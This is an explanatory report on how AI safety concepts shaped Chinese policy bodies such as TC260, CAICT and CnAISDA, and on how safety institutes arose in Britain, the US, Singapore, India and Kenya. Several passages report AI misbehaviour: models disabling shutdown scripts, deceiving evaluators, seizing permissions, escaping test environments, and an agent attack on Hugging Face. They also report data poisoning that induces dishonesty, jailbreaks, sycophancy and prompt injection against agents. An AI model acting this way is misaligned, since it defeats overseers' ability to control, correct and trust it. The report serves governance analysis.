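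### What CnAISDA has done since

Concordia AI counts a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as the association's first major public activity after Paris. It was also the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Xue spoke. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning may matter more than a famous scientist's, because CAICT tests models and advises the industry ministry. The association also used the session to release Chinese companies' revised voluntary safety commitments, which CAICT and an industry alliance had drawn up.

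At the same conference a year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on evaluation, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The available account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), is by the Institute for AI International Governance, one of the co-hosts.

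Yao opened the meeting by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. He described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models. He also argued that countries could build trust through shared standards and reproducible tests. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognize each other's standards.

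The agenda was more technical than the Paris document, and testing had become a main subject. But the speakers presented work by Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the hosts announced no joint test or agreement. Participants also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, which apparently was still unsettled seventeen months after the launch.

Bodies other than CnAISDA seem to have developed most of China's domestic safety policy. In September and October 2026, the headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter covered the regulator's warnings about loss of control, a new version of the safety framework from the standards committee TC260, and talks with the United States. None mentioned CnAISDA. Headlines are a crude measure of its involvement, though, and its members may have contributed to any of this work under their own names.

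### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

China now has a much more ambitious channel for AI diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organization in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The next day, Xi presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, while WAICO was still being set up, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

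WAICO differs from CnAISDA in almost every respect. It is an organization of governments, with a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists WAICO's priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places and open AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, according to Caixin Global (2026). In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Slovak institute, calls WAICO mostly a container for AI activities that China already pursued with individual countries.

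The membership lists are the best evidence that WAICO has not taken over CnAISDA's work. Of the ten founding members of the safety institutes' network, only Kenya is on SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members. None of the six foreign countries that the Tsinghua institute named at the July 2026 meeting is on the list. That meeting took place two days after the WAICO signing, and the Tsinghua institute still described CnAISDA as "representing China" in its dealings with AI safety institutions. China therefore has WAICO for governments that mainly want access to AI, and CnAISDA for experts and officials from countries that test it.

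WAICO has overtaken CnAISDA in political importance. The foreign minister signed WAICO's founding agreement and the president announced it, whereas it took five months for any official to confirm that the government supported CnAISDA. WAICO has also taken on the most diplomatic parts of the Paris document, namely the UN's central role and help for developing countries. That leaves CnAISDA with the parts closest to what the foreign institutes do, and these have less political backing in China.

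WAICO and CnAISDA could still conflict over standards. RCC, an intergovernmental communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's main functions, and CnAISDA wants to promote safety standards. WAICO's council may also create working groups. If it creates one on safety testing, CnAISDA's members would be the obvious Chinese institutions to staff it, and they might then have little reason to keep a separate association with no budget.

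## What changed when AI safety concepts entered Chinese policy?

Chinese institutions have taken up foreign descriptions of AI's dangers much more readily than foreign promises to stop when a danger becomes too great. By September 2026 the standards committee TC260 was warning about models that resist shutdown and deceive their testers. But when 17 Chinese companies adopted safety commitments in December 2024, they named no level of risk at which they would stop. Officials have also added their own concerns, such as American export controls.

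### What *anquan* and "controllable" can mean

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents and unintended behaviour, from security, which concerns attackers. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders it as "safety/security" in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Officials who endorse AI *anquan* may therefore be thinking of biological weapons, hacked servers or forbidden political content.

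In discussions of national security, *anquan* covers even more. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an essay from a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The essay's list of AI risks includes deepfakes, cyberattacks and developing AI more slowly than other countries. Under this definition, pausing AI development would reduce some *anquan* risks but increase the risk of falling behind.

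"Controllable", from the official slogan that technology must be safe, reliable and controllable, has at least three meanings:

- Control by people. Someone can correct the system or switch it off.
- Control by the Party. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A chatbot that obeys its users but discusses banned subjects is under human control and outside the Party's.
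- Control by domestic firms. No foreign supplier can cut the technology off. In the mid-2010s, Chinese bank regulators used "secure and controllable" in rules that favoured domestic equipment.

The third meaning still affects safety policy. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists among AI's safety risks the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

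*Shikong*, the term for loss of control, is narrower but also unsettled. Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua, CISS, found no established Chinese definition of it for AI. The center's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes between a system no longer following rules or people's wishes and people no longer being able to manage it. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can switch it off. Chinese drafters have also used the term for loss of control over knowledge about weapons, so a Chinese text that mentions *shikong* may have nothing to do with AI taking over.

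### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese version

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed "AI Safety Commitments" from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Three of the 17, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the Seoul commitments.

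| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese version, December 2024 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Identify and reduce risks throughout development, and test models rigorously | Kept |
| Thresholds | Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with input from home governments and others | No separate pledge | Dropped |
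| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | No separate pledge | Dropped |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Give resources to dedicated safety teams | Kept, in more specific form |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Increase transparency and enable external oversight | Kept in general terms, without the published framework |
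| Security | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Protect data, software and hardware | Broadened |
| Research | Keep improving the methods for assessing and reducing risk | Advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots | Kept, with a new emphasis |

A company that promises only to test its models can still release them whatever the results. Setting a threshold for stopping in advance makes that harder, because outsiders can compare the test results with the threshold.

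When CAICT's staff asked signatories for details of their safety work, they referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Concordia AI reported. Both documents tie stricter safeguards to specific levels of capability. The references are strong evidence of borrowing, and they make it unlikely that the thresholds are missing because the drafters didn't know about them. The drafters may have wanted a text that 17 quite different companies could sign. They may also have thought that the state, rather than a company, should decide which risks are intolerable. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

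Compliance with both sets of commitments has been uneven, and neither carries a penalty. Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. In December 2025 the American evaluation organization METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. In China, CAICT gave companies until 15 March 2025 to describe their safety teams and test datasets, so that it could compile good practice. That is more follow-up than a voluntary pledge usually gets, but the public can check little of what companies report to a ministry's think tank. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate alliance commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

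### Red and yellow lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which brought back the missing thresholds. It is a template for developers of general-purpose AI, with six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider risks to society.

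A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching one. Together they define three zones:

- Green. The developer can release the model and monitor it routinely.
- Yellow. The developer must strengthen safeguards and restrict how people use the model.
- Red. The developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

To place a model, analysts look at where people will use it, who or what could cause harm, and whether the model has the abilities that the harm requires. For example, a model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus poses a much greater risk if anyone can download it than if only a few approved laboratories can use it. A test score alone therefore can't show that a model has crossed a red line, but it can be a reason to investigate.

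The laboratory's researchers applied the method to recent Chinese and foreign models that month. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. In later tests, they found that making 1 to 5 percent of a model's training data misleading was enough to make the model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

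The framework stays closer to its foreign models than the other Chinese documents in this section because it keeps both the thresholds and the duty to stop. It also adds a local justification, the "45-degree law" that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed in 2024. Under this law, safety should improve at the same rate as capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. The law fits the official formula of balancing development and security, and its use here is a clear case of what Acharya calls grafting.

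No company has to use the framework. Its best route into policy is probably through Zhou, who has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a state body that evaluates security. They may have different ideas about which risks come first. The group's priorities for 2026 include agents, the grading of AI applications by risk, chatbots that imitate people and the protection of personal data.

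### Loss of control in three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. The framework lists risks with a countermeasure for each. It isn't binding, but its drafters come from agencies and companies that also write standards.

| Version | How the drafters describe loss of control | What they propose |
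|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | General provisions on human control, alignment with human values and emergency response |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Final decisions by humans at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
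| 3.0, September 2026 | Some models already resist shutdown, hide their abilities and break out of test environments | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, plus a separate risk framework for agents |

The scenario in version 1.0 closely resembles foreign warnings. Six months earlier, scientists at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had named self-copying and power-seeking as red lines. But Western researchers had discussed both for years, so the resemblance doesn't identify a source. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, later quoted Geoffrey Hinton and the Dialogues' Venice meeting in a commentary on the framework. This shows that at least some of the framework's Chinese interpreters were reading these warnings. It doesn't show what the drafters had read, because the commentary came out after the framework. The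 emphasis on self-awareness seems to be Chinese, since most foreign researchers don't consider it necessary for a loss of control.

In version 2.0, the drafters made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The drafters also went further on weapons, warning that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and proposing to keep sensitive material out of training data.

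The biggest change came in version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026. In version 1.0, Geopolitechs classed AI escaping human control as a "derivative" risk, alongside job losses and electricity use. Version 3.0 still mentions it there but also lists unauthorized behaviour among the flaws of models themselves, next to ordinary faults such as invented facts. This behaviour includes seizing permissions and outside resources, deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions. Listing it as a model flaw means engineers have to deal with it in existing products and can't dismiss it as a distant scenario.

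TC260 supports this with examples from unnamed "industry reports". Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working, which matches experiments on OpenAI models that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025. Others broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems, which is almost certainly a reference to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The drafters left out the names and so presented foreign incidents as general properties of AI, which would apply to Chinese models too.

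The drafters also wrote that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that its pace may exceed what people can foresee and control. They call for "attention and vigilance" but do not ask anyone to slow down. They propose research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, but in the same passage they call innovation and development the first priority.

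It is debatable whether the framework is intended for foreign governments. Two days before the Xi–Trump meeting in Washington, Concordia AI published Brief #29, on what the new framework revealed "before Xi meets Trump". But TC260 releases the framework each year during China's Cybersecurity Week, so the release date is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers, partly because it was released at that event rather than at the United Nations a week later.

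They also expected Chinese institutions to turn the framework into binding standards faster than American ones would. This has happened unevenly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future standards. Those on labelling AI-generated content took effect within the year. The plan also proposed a guide to "guardrails" against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone was writing it. China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, as AI Safety in China reported.

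Rules on AI agents have moved faster because agents are already causing problems. In early 2026 Chinese users rushed to install OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a person's computer. Cybersecurity agencies warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a manual on using it safely. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions. The guidelines also state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software flaws. Practical guidance in China therefore now covers human control, though only in the limited sense of being able to stop a malfunctioning assistant.

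### CAICT's frontier tests

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests that it had first launched in 2024. The original covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. The new version adds tests for particular industries, tests for agents, and a category called frontier safety, with four subjects:

- self-awareness in models;
- deception;
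- loss of control;
- misuse in dangerous fields.

Staff at a foreign AI safety institute would recognize most of this list, but CAICT uses the tests in a way that resembles product certification. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publishes the results, mostly without naming the models. Certification gives companies a commercial reason to take part. But companies that expect to do badly can stay away, and customers can't avoid the worst performers when the results are anonymous.

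CAICT's announced tests for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when the frontier tests would follow. In early results, agents on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe tasks. In November CAICT published results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. Across 26 models the average rate was 9.4 percent and the highest was 25.5 percent, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). A low sycophancy rate doesn't show that people could stop the model.

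CAICT's slow start on the frontier tests fits its earlier judgement that loss of control is a medium-to-low priority. It has been more active where frontier risks overlap with ordinary cybersecurity. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for risks in writing code, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. AI Safety in China reported that, in a later round, CAICT found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

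One joint test shows how *anquan* can change the purpose of a foreign research method. Western researchers read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, partly to look for signs of deception. CAICT and the company Ant Group examined the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories. They called this "a new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI.

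### What Chinese readers learn from Western essays

Foreign ideas also reach China through the media, where editors change them before any official is involved. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays. All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years:

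- "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter each other from building such a system.
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the United States and China.
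- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, surveys the risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

Of the 61 sources, 85 percent took no position on the essay they covered. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a grave threat. One financial news site translated almost all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

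The study attributes these omissions to individual writers and editors rather than to state orders, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some outlets discussed the rivalry openly. That is plausible, but editors who know what the state dislikes may omit it without being ordered to. The omissions probably helped the rest of the argument circulate, because few Chinese outlets could have printed the full version. But they also removed one reason Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry about AI, which is who might control it. A reader who sees only the technical warnings may be surprised that both support restrictions on China.

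Neutral coverage shows that the essays were available and that most writers did not dismiss them, but not that readers agreed. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, a small audience for China, and state-affiliated bodies took little interest. These editors removed Western criticism of China, whereas the official drafters at TC260 brought the rivalry into their list of safety risks by adding criticism of foreign export controls.

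### The ideas that met resistance

A coordinated slowdown of frontier AI has had the least success. In September 2026 Amodei proposed one in an essay that also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. The foreign ministry's spokesman responded with a sharp rebuke on 14 September (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). On the same day as the rebuke, TC260 released version 3.0, with its warning about self-improving AI. Chinese officials thus accepted much of an American company's description of the danger but rejected the company's remedy.

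Resistance to limits on open-weight models has been less absolute. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

In Paris, Fu Ying had answered Yoshua Bengio's warning about open models by arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. According to the BBC, Bengio conceded that outsiders could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT. But if an open model is found to give useful help with a pathogen, publishing a corrected version won't stop anyone who wants that help from keeping the old one. Fu's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary faults than for rare, catastrophic misuse.

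Both sides of the argument now appear in TC260's framework. Version 2.0 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only countermeasure was to assess how flaws spread from one model to another. Version 3.0 criticizes closed models because the company alone designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. It also criticizes open models because users may remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. The first criticism resembles Fu's position and the second Bengio's, though neither argument was unique to them.

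There was evidence for both sides in 2026. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because restricted American models proved less useful. In August, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment. The same month, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking as American models. Z.ai presented it as a tool for defenders but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed it once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

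The Chinese government has strong reasons to keep its models open. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may earn China goodwill. The article infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials have also tended to see the danger elsewhere. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model, could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

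This position may be changing for the most capable systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests the government may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. China also adopted new AI export controls in the autumn, which Concordia AI described in October as "not the end of open weight".

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, had already proposed sorting models into three tiers, based on their capability and how widely they could spread, and creating a permanent centre to assess the risks. They did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. Their top tier is for models that would pose serious threats if malicious actors obtained them. If officials adopted that tier and restricted the release of such models, China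 would have a binding version of the thresholds that its companies left out in 2024.

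## How did AI safety ideas enter other governments?

The Chinese experts who wanted an AI safety institute mostly kept their university posts, and they got a network without staff or a budget. Their British counterparts joined the government. By November 2023, less than five months after the first of them took charge, they were running a state institute that could hire researchers and test unreleased models. The United States, Singapore, India and Kenya adopted parts of the same idea, with very different budgets and different views about which dangers to look for.

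### From an essay to an institute in Britain

Researchers in Britain had studied the dangers of advanced AI for about a decade before ministers took much interest. Many worked in Oxford, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Some of their funding came from donors in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. The largest donor in this field was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

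In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce was mainly meant to help Britain build and use them. That same month Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in AI companies including Anthropic, published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for slowing the race toward "God-like AI". In June the government made him the taskforce's chair.

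Officials modelled the UK's AI taskforce on the one that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines, and promised the "same agility and delegated authority", according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, which gave him far more access than a professor on a Chinese ministry's expert committee has.

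When Hogarth arrived, the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' total years of experience in the field. The total rose from 3 to 50 in eleven weeks, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). By the end of October it was 150. The measure is crude, because ten people with one year's experience each count the same as one person with ten, but it shows how little experience the department started with. Hogarth couldn't match AI companies' salaries, so he recruited by appealing to the mission.

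Matt Clifford connected the taskforce to the rest of government. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired the government's agency for ambitious research. In 2023 he was one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. The board brought together scientists who feared dangerous models and officials who would have to deal with them. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

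Jade Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing artificial general intelligence. She had earlier researched the same subject at Oxford. She became the institute's chief technology officer the following spring and later also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

It is hard to separate these people's influence from Sunak's own interest. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and announced the summit in early June, before Hogarth's appointment. Rajkumar was already in the department, and Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" its work on frontier AI. So Hogarth cannot have put AI safety on the prime minister's agenda by himself, and he probably had more effect on what the taskforce did. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and its progress reports are about testing models built by others.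 A chair with different priorities might have spent much of its £100 million on developing a British chatbot instead.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Its researchers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, worked on the public models they tested. The institute also released Inspect, free software for running such tests.

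The call to slow down did not become government policy. In the same progress report, Hogarth listed the main tenets of British strategy, including that premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation. The institute could measure a model's dangers, but the company still decided whether to release it. The commitments Chinese companies made in December 2024 also leave that decision to the companies.

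### The criticism of donor-linked advisers

Critics objected that many of the people moving into government knew one another, shared a philosophy and had relied on the same donors. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the British campaign group The Citizens, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and identified several effective altruists in it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) noted that effective altruist causes had taken tens of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur then on trial for fraud, and questioned whether public money was serving private interests.

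Politico made a similar case about Washington that October. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of technology fellows in key Senate offices through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments, and on two congressional committees that would help write AI rules, according to an extract on the website The Living Library. Critics feared that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from rules restricting technology companies now. A week later, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that several well-funded groups had recently appeared there, most with links to effective altruism.

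Defenders of the fellowships replied that governments badly needed the expertise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes how policymakers had already struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Outside funding also had a precedent, as scientific societies had paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considered it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. That precedent doesn't answer his objection, especially when one donor supports so many people working on one subject.

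The British government replied mostly by describing procedure. The taskforce's appointments followed the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy, and its spending was subject to Treasury controls. Hogarth was responsible for identifying and addressing his own conflicts, which was unlikely to satisfy anyone who already distrusted him.

The taskforce's choice of partners partly supports both sides. By October 2023 it had eleven, and Open Philanthropy had funded at least four of them or their parent organizations: ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and RAND. But the partners also included the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped design tests for social effects, and commercial firms such as the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, joined at the same time as Leung.

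In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth thanked researchers who had told their friends to join and people who had used "their goodwill with company leaders" to help the taskforce. This help partly explains how he hired so fast. Relying on informal contacts also meant that people outside this circle had less chance to influence which risks the taskforce studied first.

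The charge of distraction is harder to prove. Three years later, Britain still had no law compelling companies to give the institute their models, as the critics would have predicted. The network probably decided which dangers British officials measured, but Sunak's government had published its plan for light regulation in March 2023, before the taskforce existed.

### The United States

The American institute had prominent leaders but much less money. In February 2024 the Biden administration appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. Kelly, a White House economic adviser, had worked on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She knew how to get agencies to act but relied on others for the technical case.

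Much of that case came from the network that Politico had described. The Washington Examiner reported that Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the next week. He was presumably referring to Biden's order. His remark is evidence that RAND had access, though the head of a think tank has good reason to tell his staff that their work matters.

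Paul Christiano carried ideas between the United States and Britain more directly than anyone else in this comparison. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, or making language models do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. In September 2023 Christiano joined the British taskforce's advisory board, and ARC Evals became one of its partners. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute. The British government was therefore using American methods for testing frontier models before Christiano, their best-known advocate, joined the American government.

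His appointment met resistance at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff had threatened to resign because they feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. NIST's authority depends on its reputation for neutral measurement. Acharya's warning about proponents who look like agents of outsiders seems to apply even when the outsiders are a domestic social movement.

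NIST also changed the idea because it is not a regulator, so the US institute worked through guidelines and voluntary agreements. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. It had also agreed in April 2024 to work with the British institute on tests and standards, and that November the two published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model.

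### Singapore, India and Kenya

Singapore adopted AI safety ideas through institutions it already had. In 2022 its government released AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. It also funded a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it designated as its AI safety institute in May 2024. Lam Kwok Yan, the computer scientist who ran the centre, also led the institute. The people who carried the idea already worked for or with the state, so they did not need a public campaign, and outsiders can see little of how they made their case.

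Singapore's testers paid particular attention to language and culture, because safeguards that developers build mainly in English may fail elsewhere. In late 2024 a government agency and Humane Intelligence, the American nonprofit that Chowdhury co-founded, organized a contest in which people from nine Asian countries looked for bias in chatbots. Singapore and Japan then led joint tests with other countries' institutes in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. British evaluators used similar methods but might have given these risks lower priority.

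Singapore is also one of the few places where American and Chinese AI researchers can easily meet. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 participants, who drew up *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The lead authors included Bengio, Max Tegmark, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. *The Singapore Consensus* divides research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It covers what scientists should study and commits no government to limiting what its companies may build, which probably explains why such a mixed group could sign.

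India's ministry of electronics and information technology set up the country's AI safety institute. In January 2025 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a "hub and spoke" design in which universities and other institutions would share the research. Their projects dealt mainly with bias, deepfakes, privacy and tools suited to Indian conditions. Safe and trusted AI received only about 0.2 percent of the budget for the national AI programme that the government approved in March 2024, or about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million) out of 103.7 billion.

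The Indian expert most like Xue Lan is Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He represented India on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* and later chaired the committee that drafted national guidelines on AI governance. The final guidelines, published in November 2025, gave the safety institute a role in testing and advice and included the principle "innovation over restraint". Ravindran's committee therefore helped define the work of the institute, but it was formed too late to explain why the government founded it.

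Kenya has no frontier AI laboratory, though workers in Nairobi labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI's safety filters, some for less than two dollars an hour. Kenya's main representative in international AI discussions is Philip Thigo, whom President William Ruto appointed special envoy on technology in 2023. Thigo, who served on the same United Nations advisory body as Zeng Yi, has pressed for African countries to have a say in how others test and govern the AI systems that African countries import.

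Thigo had an official mandate and foreign contacts, but no large testing body behind him. The most visible result was Kenya's place in the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to create the network. The United States announced Kenya as a founding member that September, four months after Ruto's state visit to Washington. American diplomats wanted closer ties with Kenya, and a network of mostly rich countries had good reason to want an African member. Thigo made Kenya a credible choice, but these interests might have led to an invitation without him.

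Kenya has since avoided exclusive commitments and is also listed as a member of the Chinese-led WAICO. Its national AI strategy of March 2025 focuses on infrastructure, data, and local research and innovation. The Kenyan government joined an AI safety network partly to gain influence over technology made elsewhere.

### When political support changed

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025, with different consequences. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore still covered the risks that had worried Hogarth, but some of the social harms his critics cared about became marginal to its work.

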